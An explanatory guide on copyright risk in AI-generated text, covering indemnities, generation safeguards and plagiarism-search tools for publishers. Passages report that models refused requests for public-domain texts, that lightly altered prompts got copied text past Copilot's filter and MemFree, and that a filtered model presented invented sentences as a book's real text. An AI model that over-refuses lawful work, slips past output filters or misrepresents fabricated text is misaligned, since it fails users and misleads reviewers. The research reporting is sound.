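The exclusion for modified output is a problem for publishers because they edit almost every article. CMS advises users to check AI text carefully and, if possible, revise it comprehensively to avoid infringement, but revising may forfeit the indemnity. If an editor changed the introduction but left a copied paragraph untouched, coverage could depend on whether the contract excludes the whole edited text or only claims that arise from the edits. Revising is still usually better, because avoiding a claim is worth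 more than having someone else pay for it.

A provider's indemnity normally protects only the customer who signed the contract. The customer usually has to report the claim promptly and let the provider run the defence. A publisher that settles with the rights holder without first telling the provider may have to bear the cost itself.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet this requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined to.

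Signatories to the code's copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about them in the documentation. These commitments apply whether a company uses the model in its own chatbot or supplies it to another business. Signatories also provide a contact point for rights holders' complaints.

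This commitment refers to training content, so it doesn't clearly cover an article that a chatbot fetches from the web while answering. It also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will catch every copied passage, and following the code isn't a defence to infringement. A writer therefore can't treat a provider's signature on the code as clearance for a particular answer. The ban on infringing uses may help the provider, because indemnities usually exclude customers who broke the terms.

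### A freelancer, a magazine and a complaint

Suppose an American magazine pays a freelancer $600 for an article about lighthouse keepers. The freelancer asks a chatbot for a draft, using a free account and an ordinary prompt that names no source. The draft copies 150 distinctive words nearly verbatim from a historian's essay. Neither the freelancer nor the editor notices, and the magazine publishes the article in print and online. The historian, who registered the copyright in the essay years ago, complains.

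The historian has a strong claim against the magazine, which copied and distributed the passage, and can also sue the freelancer, who copied it into the draft and supplied it for publication. If a court holds both liable for the same publication, the historian can receive only one statutory award for the essay, but can collect it in full from either. The historian will probably pursue the magazine, which is easier to find and more likely to have the money.

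Whether the provider is also liable depends on who causes a chatbot's outputs, which is the question before Judge Lee. If users do, the freelancer rather than the provider made the first copy. If the provider does, the historian can also sue the provider for generating the answer, but the magazine still printed it. The Munich court's reasoning would favour the historian, because the freelancer's prompt did not provoke the copying.

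The magazine settles for $3,000 and spends another $2,000 on a lawyer. If the freelancer guaranteed in the contract that the article was original and agreed to cover any resulting losses, the magazine can demand the whole $5,000, more than eight times the fee. It may recover much less if the freelancer can't pay. Without such a clause, the magazine may have to pay most of the cost. The freelancer can't make the provider pay, because a free account has no indemnity.

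If the freelancer had used a business account with an indemnity, the provider might have covered the historian's claim against the freelancer. But it wouldn't normally have covered the claim against the magazine, which isn't its customer. The indemnity might not have covered the magazine's demand for repayment either, because that demand is based on the freelancer's promise of originality rather than on a copyright the magazine owns.

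If a staff member had generated the article through the magazine's own business account, the magazine could ask the provider to take over the defence, provided that the filters were on and nobody had asked for the historian's work. But the provider might refuse if a copy editor had rewritten the passage.

Whoever pays, the magazine should take the passage offline while it investigates the complaint. If it knowingly leaves infringing text up, it can no longer claim to be an innocent infringer, and a court could find the continued publication wilful and award statutory damages of up to $150,000.

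## Lowering the risk while generating

Writers can make copied passages less likely through their choice of task, source material and instructions. The provider can do so by changing the training, restricting which words the model may write, or checking each answer before the writer sees it. None of these measures stops all copied text, and several also block text that the writer has the right to publish.

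### Tasks, notes and sources

Aerni and colleagues found far more overlap in factual articles than in stories. A writer who needs a factual article can lower the risk by asking for an outline, a list of objections, or comments on a paragraph they have already drafted, rather than finished prose. If a person writes the sentences from an outline, the article is unlikely to contain a paragraph the model copied.

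Asking a model to continue published prose is much riskier. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B continue excerpts from copyrighted novels, and the copied strings mostly began near the start of the continuation. A writer who has pasted in such text should therefore check the first few sentences of the answer most carefully.

Supplying one's own notes probably helps, because the model then has specific content to put into words. The evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o copied only short runs of words when given detailed plot summaries, but they didn't compare this with requests without a summary. Notes help only if they are in the writer's own words. If they include a sentence pasted from a newspaper, the model may copy it into the draft without quotation marks.

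A writer working from published sources can list the facts from several articles, check the list for borrowed phrases, and give a model only that list in a new conversation. The model then can't copy the articles' sentences from its prompt, but it could still have memorized them if the articles were published before its training data was collected. The procedure is similar to clean-room design in engineering, where a team receives a product's specifications but never sees the product, so it can't copy it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) uses clean-room design as a model for copyright protection.

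If the model searches the web, the writer should keep the source display on and save each page the model used. It also helps to ask the model to put borrowed sentences in quotation marks and name the source beside them. The writer still needs the saved pages to check the result, because models sometimes credit a quotation to the wrong person, and a sentence without quotation marks may still have been copied.

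### Asking for original wording

Aerni and colleagues tested whether an instruction reduces copying. They reran 220 of their prompts, covering 11 kinds of task, with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before the user's request. One version was adapted from the general-purpose prompt for Anthropic's Claude chatbot. In the other, they asked for text "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet", and added that nobody should be able to find a few of its words by searching online.

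Asking for original text lowered the average overlap rate of the Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%. The rates of the GPT and Claude models fell by at least 3 percentage points. The general-purpose prompt had a smaller effect, and made almost no difference to matches longer than about 100 characters. Asking for original text made long matches rarer, but the models still sometimes reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters, which is more than 100 words.

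The instruction is easy to add, so it is worth including. But much of the improvement may come from fewer stock phrases, and a draft with a low overlap rate can still contain one long copied paragraph.

Telling a model not to copy may achieve even less when the prompt contains published text. He and colleagues told three large models not to output copyrighted material and then gave them excerpts from 16 novels. The instruction hardly reduced copying, and Qwen 2.5 72B copied slightly more with it. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so a commercial chatbot would probably do better.

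Some services also let users set the temperature, which controls how randomly the system picks each token. Adjusting it within the ordinary range is not a useful safeguard. Aerni and colleagues found nearly the same overlap at a typical temperature of 0.7 as at 0, where the system always picks the most probable token.

### Changes to the training

Models mostly memorize repeated text, so providers delete duplicates from the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a pragmatic measure but points out that a model may still memorize a text that appears only once.

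Removing duplicate documents also leaves quotations in place. If 500 articles quote the same paragraph of a speech, the articles are not duplicates of each other, and deleting 499 of them would discard a lot of useful text. Cohen defines a stricter standard, a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. Such a dataset could include a novel or a parody that borrows its text, but not both. Several critics consider this infeasible for the huge collections used to train large models. Cohen considers this concern justified but thinks smaller collections might meet the standard.

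Differential privacy is a more drastic change. It adds random noise during training, so that no single text can have much influence on the finished model. Cohen proves that, with a golden dataset, it limits a user's risk of copying to roughly

e^ε × β × N

ε measures how much influence one text can have, and N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data draws on. β is the highest probability that the same user would copy a work if the model had been trained without it. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million, so even a very careful user gets a weak guarantee. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest. The noise also makes models worse. Ippolito and colleagues reported in 2022 that no leading large language model used the technique.

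Providers also train models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, but some models refuse requests for public-domain text too. In *SHIELD*'s tests, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of requests for famous public-domain poems and 75% of those for public-domain books, while GPT-4o refused 2% or less of either. Refusals also do little to help a writer whose request doesn't mention a copyrighted work.

### Restricting the next word

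A provider can also intervene while the model is generating text. Ippolito and colleagues developed a method called MemFree, which prevents the model from completing any word sequence on a list. For each proposed token, the software checks whether that token and the nine before it form a sequence on the list. If they do, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the system picks another.

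The lookup has to be fast because it happens at every token, so MemFree stores the list as a Bloom filter, a long row of zeros and ones. A formula assigns each forbidden sequence several positions in the row, and the software sets those positions to one. If any of a new sequence's positions is still zero, the sequence can't be on the list. If all are one, it almost certainly is. The filter never misses a listed sequence, but it occasionally forbids a harmless one because other sequences happen to have set all its positions to one. By listing only sequences that occurred repeatedly, the researchers reduced the filter for 800 gigabytes of text to 1.6 gigabytes.

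In *SHIELD*'s tests, the longest passage that Llama 3 copied from copyrighted bestsellers fell from 98 words to 15 when MemFree was used. But when asked for the first 100 words of *Harry Potter*, the model began with the real opening, departed from it to avoid a forbidden sequence, and continued with invented sentences about the Dursleys' neighbours. It presented the result as the book's text, so a reviewer who wanted a short, lawful quotation could publish a false one.

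The method that He and colleagues propose needs no list. It combines a large model with a small "safe" one that they trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the software mixes the two models' probabilities:

mixed probability ∝ (safe model's probability)^w × (large model's probability)^(1 − w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The software chooses it to keep the mixture as close as possible to the large model while staying within a set distance of the safe one. After "once upon a", both models favour "time", so the mixture can stay close to the large model. If the large model gives the next word of a novel a probability of 99% and the safe model gives it 1%, the large model has probably memorized the passage, and the software shifts the mixture towards the safe model. The software also starts more cautiously if the prompt looks memorized.

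He and colleagues compared methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama 3.1 70B and the safe model. With their method, 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 37% for MemFree and 9% for the safe model alone. A judge model rated the fluency of continuations of novels at 4.0 out of 5 for their method and 3.2 for MemFree. Generating text with their method took only about 1.1 times as long. The method requires access to the probabilities of every token, so a publisher could use it with a downloaded model but not with an ordinary chatbot.

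### A mathematical guarantee and its limits

The two-model method satisfies a version of near access-freeness, a condition that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed. They compare a model with a hypothetical safe model that had no access to a particular work C. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every copyrighted work C, its output probabilities differ from the safe model's by at most k bits. In the strictest version, this implies

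p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(copy of C | x)

The left side is the probability that the protected model answers x with something substantially similar to C. The right side is 2^k times the safe model's probability of doing so. With k = 10, the multiplier is 1,024, so if the safe model would produce a similar text once in a trillion attempts, the protected model would do so at most about once in a billion. A model without access to a novel would almost never write a long passage from it by chance, so a small k should make copying very unlikely.

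Vyas and colleagues acknowledged that their condition can't rule out infringement in all settings. If a user puts a whole poem in the prompt and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the condition allows the copy.

Cohen later proved that models can meet the condition and still let users copy training texts word for word. One weakness is that the condition limits each answer separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1. A second model stores a novel as binary digits and answers each prompt with the next digit. Each of its answers has a probability of 1, compared with 1/2 under the safe model, so the second model satisfies the condition with k = 1. Yet a user who sends enough prompts can recover the whole novel.

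A single prompt can be enough to reproduce a copyrighted work if k may vary from prompt to prompt. To build a near access-free model, Vyas and colleagues train two models on separate halves of the data, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and combine them to favour text that both can produce. If one model always answers a certain description with a memorised book, and the other has even a tiny chance of writing that book, the book is the only text they have in common, so the combined model reproduces it every time. In Cohen's example, a request for rhyming advice about life could return the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, although the prompt contains none of its wording. The model still technically meets the near access-free condition, but k for that prompt is so large that the condition gives no protection.

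Cohen designed these models to fail, and accepts that near access-freeness may provide useful protection in many ordinary settings. Cohen also credits Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann with a legal objection. Someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Comparing a model with a "safe" one therefore helps little if the safe model's training data included another copy of the work.

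### How an output filter works

Providers don't publish every detail of their output filters, but a typical one works in five steps:

1. The provider collects the texts it wants to detect, cuts them into short overlapping sequences, and stores these in an index with a link to each source.
2. The software removes unimportant differences from the model's answer, such as extra spaces.
3. It cuts the answer into sequences of the same length and looks up each one in the index.
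4. It joins neighbouring sequences that match the same source and measures the length of the combined match.
5. If the match is longer than a set threshold, the software blocks the answer, has the model rewrite the passage, or shows the passage with a link to its source.

The link is the most useful result for a publisher, because the later search can start from it. Blocking can be confusing if the service doesn't explain it. Aerni and colleagues sometimes received a RECITATION error from Gemini 1.5, while OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence.

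GitHub publishes the matching threshold for its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of the public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the user's settings, it either discards a matching suggestion or shows where the code appears and any licence it found. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match. The index excludes private repositories and code from outside GitHub, and GitHub updates it only every few months. Among suggestions that appear as the user types, Copilot checks only those the user accepts unchanged.

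Each response from Google's Gemini API, the interface that other companies' software uses, includes fields for the reason the model stopped and for any citations, according to Google Cloud's reference page. According to a reply in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the stop reason RECITATION means the output may resemble text from copyrighted sources in the training data.

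Microsoft offers a filter to companies that build their own products with language models. When the filter became generally available, Shao (2024) explained that it scans the model's answers for matches with an index of third-party text. Microsoft's current page lists song lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web content as the material it covers. A separate check covers code, but its index stops at 6 April 2023. A clean result from any of these services means only that the filter found no match in its index. That index may not include an article published this morning that a chatbot has just retrieved.

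### Copies that filters miss and lawful text they block

Exact matching is easy to evade, even by accident. If a model copies a 100-word passage but changes every tenth word, a filter that looks for ten identical words in a row will find nothing, although 90% of the words are the same.

Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that copied text with small changes can get past a filter meant to block it. They asked Copilot to complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, and its filter stopped the copy. When they gave some of the variables French names, Copilot wrote the same function with French names and the filter let it through. Prose could get past a filter in the same way, because GPT-3 and Google's PaLM often continued famous speeches, novels and lyrics from memory when the prompt was entirely in lower case or had double spaces, and they kept the altered format.

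Models also got past the MemFree filter without any such trick, by producing close copies with spelling mistakes, different punctuation, or "&" instead of "and". When Ippolito and colleagues counted close copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorized text. Today's filters may handle some of these changes better. But looser matching also flags more text that nobody copied, just as a shorter threshold flags more stock phrases.

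Filters also block text that the user may lawfully publish, because a match shows that the words exist elsewhere but not who may use them. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a user of another Google forum reports that Gemini kept stopping while extracting text from documents that the user's organization held the rights to. Stating this in the prompt didn't help. The person who started the earlier thread had processed about 24,000 files from the US Food and Drug Administration's website when the same error began appearing, with a patent application listed as the source. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is.

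A short quotation in a book review can trigger a filter for the same reason, even if it names the author. Providers can exempt some kinds of material. An older version of Microsoft's guide, for example, treats the parts of a recipe that have little or no copyright protection as acceptable. But a filter can't use such categories to determine whether a particular user has a licence or a good reason to quote.

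### Looking up the copyright status

*SHIELD* describes a system in which a detector first compares the request, and optionally the answer, with a database of known works. If it finds a match, a second program checks whether Project Gutenberg offers the work and, if not, queries the AI search service Perplexity about its copyright status. If the work is protected, the system adds examples to the prompt that show the model how to refuse requests for the text but still answer questions about the work or summarize it.

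The researchers tested the system by asking for the text of 50 copyrighted bestsellers or supplying their opening words:

| Model | Refusals without the system | Refusals with it | Longest copied passage without it | Longest copied passage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 100% | 119 words | 6 words |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 92% | 65 words | 3 words |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 95% | 98 words | 3 words |

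These results are a best case, because the detector's database contained the books that the researchers asked for. The researchers acknowledge that the detector can't recognize a work missing from the database, so it wouldn't protect a writer who unknowingly receives a paragraph from an obscure magazine that isn't in it.

The system did not increase refusals of public-domain books and poems, but this is weak evidence that the lookup is accurate, because the detector had not flagged those works and the system did not need to look them up. In another experiment, the researchers added the copyright examples to every request for a public-domain book, and Llama 3 refused 96% of the requests. If the lookup wrongly classified a public-domain book as copyrighted, the model would therefore usually refuse a legitimate request.

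The system's question to Perplexity also leaves out the country. In a test on 20 books that are protected in some countries but not in others, the system raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 40% to 100%. GPT-4o could therefore refuse to give a Canadian publisher the text of *The Old Man and the Sea*, even though the publisher is free to print it. The researchers suggest that providers could restrict answers by the user's location, but didn't build this into the system.

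### Which settings to record

A publisher who later finds a match will want to know how the passage got into the draft, and much of that information is hard to recover afterwards. The writer should save the following with each draft:

- the date, the service, the type of account, and the exact name and version of the model
- the whole conversation, including any system prompt and the temperature, if the service shows them
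- the notes and documents the writer supplied
- whether web search was on, with saved copies of the pages the model used
- which filter was active, and whether it was set to block matches or to show their sources
- any refusals, error messages, reasons for stopping and citations
- the model's answer before anyone edited it

The filter settings matter partly because some indemnities require customers to leave filters on. Consumer chatbots often don't show whether a filter is active, and in that case the record should say "unknown". The unedited answer shows whether a matching sentence came from the model or an editor. A publisher that uses an API should store the complete response, because saving only the text loses the stop reason and the citations.

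## Searching a draft for copied passages

Like an output filter, a search can miss a copied passage if the source isn't in its index or if the draft's wording differs too much from the source's. A better algorithm helps only with the second problem, so an editor needs to know what a tool searches as well as how it works.

### An invented draft with three matches

Suppose a regional magazine plans to publish an 800-word article on preparing a house for a flood. A chatbot with web search wrote the draft, and three passages in it come from elsewhere:

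- Match A is a 12-word stock phrase, "it is always a good idea to seek advice from a professional", which appears on thousands of web pages.
- Match B is 46 consecutive words from a newspaper feature, published last month, about a family whose house flooded. It includes the words "the water reached the third stair before midnight".
- Match C is a 180-word paraphrase of a page of government flood advice, which anyone may reuse under an open licence. It follows the page point by point but never repeats five words in a row.

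The three matches add up to 238 words, almost 30% of the draft. The editor doesn't yet know about any of them.

### Searching the web for a quoted phrase

Putting a phrase from the draft in quotation marks restricts a web search to pages with those exact words in that order. The method is free and covers recent pages, including many paywalled newspaper articles that search engines can index.

Searching for a phrase of eight to ten words from the middle of a sentence usually works well. Shorter phrases turn up more coincidental matches, and longer ones are more likely to miss a copied passage because a single changed word can prevent a match. Phrases made up mostly of names, titles or dates are poor choices because every report of the same event may contain them.

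Searching for one phrase from every sentence would find Match B. If the sentences are 20 words long, the draft has 40 of them, and any run of 46 words includes at least one whole sentence. The 40 searches take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. Searching for phrases from only five randomly chosen sentences would find Match B about one time in four.

Small changes make the search less reliable. If the model changed one word in ten at random, an eight-word phrase would survive intact only 43% of the time (0.9^8). Searching for two separate phrases from the same sentence raises the chance of at least one hit to about 68%.

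The search also finds Match A, and the thousands of results show that the phrase is common. It misses Match C. A search without results is weak evidence that a sentence is original, because search engines don't index every page. They may also drop results for efficiency or profitability, as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) points out. For text that may come from a book, the editor can repeat the search in Google Books, a searchable collection of scanned books.

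### Looking up exact word sequences

Infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, gives exact counts instead of a selection of results. *Infini-gram* (2024) explains that it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. For "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
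6. to be or not to be

Both places where "to be" occurs are now next to each other. The software can find a phrase of any length by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. A list of a trillion entries needs only about 40 halvings.

The index takes up 7 bytes per token, which is several times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed index only 44% as large as the text. It covers 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and anyone can search it through a web page.

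That index would find Match A and count its occurrences, but it would miss Match B because its newest pages date from March 2025. It also requires identical characters, so a difference in capitalization or apostrophe style can prevent a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search for collections of similar size that also finds phrases with words added, removed or replaced by words of similar meaning. This should help find near-verbatim copies, but it would probably still miss a paraphrase as loose as Match C.

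### Fingerprinting

A publisher can use fingerprinting to compare drafts with its own archive or with the pages a chatbot retrieved. The software stores a small selection of each document's word sequences and looks for the same ones in the draft. Choosing which sequences to store is difficult because the software may store different parts of a passage that two documents share, and so miss the match.

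Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, solved this problem with a method that catches every shared run above a set length. With sequences of five words and a window of four, it works as follows:

1. The software removes capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.
2. It takes every sequence of five consecutive words. The 800-word draft has 796 of them.
3. A formula called a hash function turns each sequence into a number. The same five words always give the same number, and different words almost never do.
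4. The software looks at the first four numbers and keeps the smallest, then moves along by one number and does the same again, until it reaches the end. If two numbers tie, it keeps the one further to the right. The numbers it keeps are the document's fingerprints.
5. It looks up the draft's fingerprints in an index made from the other documents and joins neighbouring hits, as an output filter does.

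The eight words quoted from Match B contain four sequences. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| Five-word sequence | Number |
|---|---|
| the water reached the third | 61 |
| water reached the third stair | 24 |
| reached the third stair before | 83 |
| the third stair before midnight | 47 |

The newspaper feature and the draft both contain these four numbers in a row. When the window covers them, the software keeps 24 in both documents, whatever text comes before or after. The same reasoning applies to any shared run of at least

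window size + sequence length − 1 = 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 words

A run of seven words contains only three shared sequences, so every window that covers them also includes at least one number from the surrounding text. That number may be the smallest in its window in one document but not in the other, so the method finds the run only sometimes. It never finds a run of four words or fewer. Match B has 42 shared sequences and would produce at least 10 shared fingerprints.

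Simpler ways of choosing sequences give no such guarantee. If the software stored every fourth sequence, adding one word to the start of a document would shift all the later ones. Another method keeps only numbers divisible by, say, 50. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of almost 30,000 characters had no fingerprint, so the software could not have found a copy of it.

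A smaller window guarantees detection of shorter shared runs but requires more storage. A window of four keeps about 40% of the numbers on average. For their web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used sequences of 50 characters and a window of 100, which kept 2% of the numbers but guaranteed detection only for shared runs of at least 149 characters. Shorter sequences find more copying but also more stock phrases. In the researchers' experience, obvious false alarms increase sharply below a certain sequence length, which depends on the type of document.

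Changed words also weaken fingerprinting. Five evenly spaced changes would leave no shared run of eight words in Match B, and nine would leave no shared run of five. In most near-verbatim copies, the changes are less evenly spaced, so some long runs remain.

The same software can ignore text that is supposed to be repeated. The publisher fingerprints its standard disclaimers and author biographies and marks them as permitted, so the software discards any match with them. The publisher could do the same for familiar stock phrases such as Match A.

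### Comparing whole documents

Some tools give a single score for how similar two documents are. A common one is the Jaccard similarity, which treats each document as a set of word sequences:

J = number of sequences in both documents ÷ number of sequences in either document

Identical documents score 1 and documents with no sequence in common score 0.

Calculating this for every pair of documents in a large collection would take too long, so many systems estimate it with a method called MinHash. The software applies the same hash function to all the sequences in both documents and keeps only the smallest number from each document. Across both documents, every distinct sequence is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two smallest numbers match only if that sequence appears in both documents, so the probability of a match equals J. The software repeats this with, for example, 100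 different hash functions and uses the share of matches as its estimate of J. Each document then needs only 100 stored numbers, whatever its length.

This works well for finding duplicate web pages but badly for finding a copied paragraph. Suppose the newspaper feature is 1,500 words long, with 1,496 sequences. Its similarity to the draft is 42 ÷ (796 + 1,496 − 42), or about 1.9%. Only about two of the 100 numbers would match, so a duplicate detector would miss the pair. Schleimer and colleagues make the same point about a paragraph from a book. If the software stores a fixed number of fingerprints per document, the paragraph and the book will probably have none in common.

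Containment, the share of one document's sequences that also appear in the other, is a better measure for this job. It is still only 5.3% for the whole draft, but it can approach 100% for the passage containing Match B if the software first splits the draft into short passages.

### Finding paraphrases

Finding match C requires a method that compares meaning. In semantic search, a language model converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. The model is trained to produce similar embeddings for passages with similar meanings, even if the passages share few words. For example, the government page might tell readers to "turn off the gas, electricity and water if it is safe", while the draft says "shut off your utilities, provided you can do so without risk". Exact matching finds no shared phrase in these sentences, but their embeddings should be close.

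To search a draft, the software cuts it into overlapping passages of perhaps 100 words and finds the published passages with the closest embeddings. This method can also find paraphrased passages, but a close match doesn't prove copying. Two people who independently write flood guides will both mention sandbags and electricity, so their guides will have a high similarity score. Because no score is high enough to establish that one passage paraphrases another, an editor has to read the pair and look for features that the subject doesn't explain, such as the same unusual example or the same order of ten points.

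Software that looks only for matching words often misses paraphrased passages. *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* reports a 2021 test of two commercial systems, Turnitin and PlagScan, on passages altered by rewriting software. The average reported match was as low as 1% for one rewriting program and 3% for another. Results varied with the source of the passage, and Turnitin reported a 100% match for almost all the Wikipedia cases. Both systems detected longer passages more often. The rewriting programs in this test mostly replaced individual words, while a current language model can also reorganize whole sentences.

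For the invented draft, the methods give these results:

| Method | Match A (stock phrase) | Match B (copied news text) | Match C (paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted-phrase web search | Found on thousands of pages | Found if the search engine has indexed the feature | Missed |
| Exact lookup in the infini-gram mini index | Found and counted | Missed, because the feature is too recent | Missed |
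| Winnowing | Found if the collection includes a page with the phrase | Found if the collection includes the feature | Missed |
| Jaccard similarity of whole documents | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Semantic search by passage | Usually missed | Probably found if the collection includes the feature | Probably found if the collection includes the page |

### What iThenticate searches

Many academic publishers use iThenticate, a Turnitin service that compares a manuscript with a large database and highlights matching text. Crossref, a membership organization that registers identifiers for scholarly publications, offers it to members as Similarity Check. According to Crossref's *Similarity Check*, a publisher can join only if at least 90% of its registered articles have links to their full text, which Turnitin adds to the database. A regional magazine would normally have to buy iThenticate directly.

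Turnitin's *Changing available search repositories* lists what the service can search:

- more than 90 billion current and deleted web pages
- more than 170 million articles from publishers, library databases, textbooks, subscription publications and books
- theses and dissertations from the ProQuest database
- scholarly works registered with Crossref, including preprints
- documents that the customer has submitted before

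Coverage is best for academic work. iThenticate advertises that it covers 96% of the 10,000 most-cited journals. That figure doesn't measure coverage of novels, local newspapers or trade magazines.

iThenticate's *Similarity Reports* explains why the service may miss a published page. Some websites block its crawler, the program that collects web pages, and the company links to the *New York Times*'s crawler rules as an example. The crawler also can't reach pages that appear only after a visitor fills in a search form. Articles from publishers outside Similarity Check may be missing, and so may PDFs that consist only of page images. Subscription articles are in the database if their publisher supplies them, but an article behind another newspaper's paywall may not be.

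If the newspaper in the example blocks iThenticate's crawler, iThenticate could miss Match B even though a quoted-phrase search finds it. iThenticate could also find copied passages that a web search misses, because it has subscription articles and deleted pages that the web search may not show.

Springer Nature's *Using Crossref Similarity Check* (2018) adds that iThenticate can't compare figures or tables, match texts in different languages, or find paraphrases. The tool would therefore miss Match C even if its database included the government page. It doesn't automatically exclude common phrases, so it may highlight Match A.

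*Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová et al., 2020) reports an independent test of 15 text-matching systems on material in eight languages. Some of the systems helped find copied text, but none could be relied on to find all of it, and they sometimes flagged original text. The systems have probably changed since then. The paper also reviews older tests, in which software did reasonably well with sources on the web but failed with translations, paraphrases and works not available electronically.

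### How a low percentage can hide a match

iThenticate divides the number of matching words by the number of words in the manuscript. Match B alone would give a score of 46 ÷ 800, or 5.75%. Match A would raise it to 7.25%, and Match C would add nothing. A publisher that opens only reports above 10% would never see the copied news text, although almost 30% of the draft comes from other sources.

Springer Nature's guide suggests looking at the score for each source instead of the total. A score of 1–5% from one source is generally not a sign of plagiarism, while a score above 10% should get a quick look. The guide gives these figures for a document of about 5,000 words, in which 5% could be 250 consecutive words. It also warns that a low score doesn't rule out plagiarism.

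High similarity scores can be just as misleading, because an article with many correctly quoted passages will score high, as will a paper that its author has already posted as a preprint. Crossref's *Understanding your Similarity Report* therefore advises publishers not to reject manuscripts automatically above a set score, though accepting them automatically below one is no safer.

The length of each continuous match is a better guide to what an editor should read first. The editor should also check the report's filters. If the publisher has set the software to ignore matches below 50 words, for example, the report will omit Match B. The bibliography filter removes everything after the bibliography's heading, so it can also hide a copied appendix.

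### Tracing text to open training data

The methods described so far find earlier copies of a passage, but they don't show whether the model saw those copies during training. OLMoTrace checks this for a few models. It comes from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes the training data for its Olmo models as well as their weights.

When an Olmo model answers a question, OLMoTrace compares the answer with the model's entire training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses an infini-gram index to find the longest strings in the answer that also occur in the data. It keeps the longer ones that contain uncommon words, about 23 strings for an answer of 450 tokens. For each string, it fetches up to 10 training documents that contain it, then highlights the strings and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues measured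 an average time of about 4.5 seconds per answer.

Some of these choices make the tool less suitable for clearing a draft. It hides the less distinctive matches, and a match can't extend past a full stop, so a copied paragraph may appear as several matches. It also ranks documents on the same subject first, and these may not include the original source of a phrase. A match doesn't prove that a particular document caused the model to write the words, because other documents may contain them too.

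Exact matching can also miss copied passages that have been altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had changed the names of variables and functions. It did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match and the remaining fragments appeared in many other documents. A copied news story with changed names and places could cause the same problem.

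Outsiders can't run this kind of trace on GPT, Claude or Gemini, because their providers keep the training data secret. Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that any provider with access to its full training data could offer the service. Downloadable weights aren't enough for a trace, because a researcher can use them only to test passages chosen in advance. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as other models with public training data.

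Even a complete trace would miss Match B if the chatbot fetched the feature from the web while answering.

### Why an AI-text detector answers a different question

A detector of AI-written text estimates whether a model or a person wrote a passage. The magazine already knows that a chatbot wrote its flood article, so this estimate gives it no new information. A detector might even classify Match B as human-written, because a journalist wrote those 46 words.

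The two questions also have different answers in practice. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran a detector called Pangram on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026). They then measured how much of the text consisted of rare expressions from existing books, both in the 200 highest-earning books with more than a quarter of their text flagged and in the 200 highest-earning books with none flagged. A rare expression was a string of at least five words that occurred in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token collection of web text.

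Rare expressions covered 41.6% of the text in the books with substantial AI text and 37.2% in the books with none. The difference is statistically significant but small, so a detector's result is a poor guide to how much a particular book overlaps with earlier ones. The average for 200 award-winning or nominated literary books was 19.1%, but those books belong to different genres, so the comparison is not close.

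Five-word matches can arise by chance, so these percentages don't measure plagiarism, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say their method can't prove copying from a particular title. An editor can still use the same tools together to check a suspicious phrase. A web search alone would miss the likely source of a phrase that appears in one or two books but not on the web.

In Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), Chakrabarty discusses a prize-winning short story that readers suspected a machine had written. A detector can give the story a score, but the score doesn't identify a source. Chakrabarty's student Xinyue Liu searched for the story's phrases with infini-gram and found that "sour tang of fermenting" resembled a line on a fan-fiction website. The resemblance is evidence that similar wording existed, but not that anyone copied the line.

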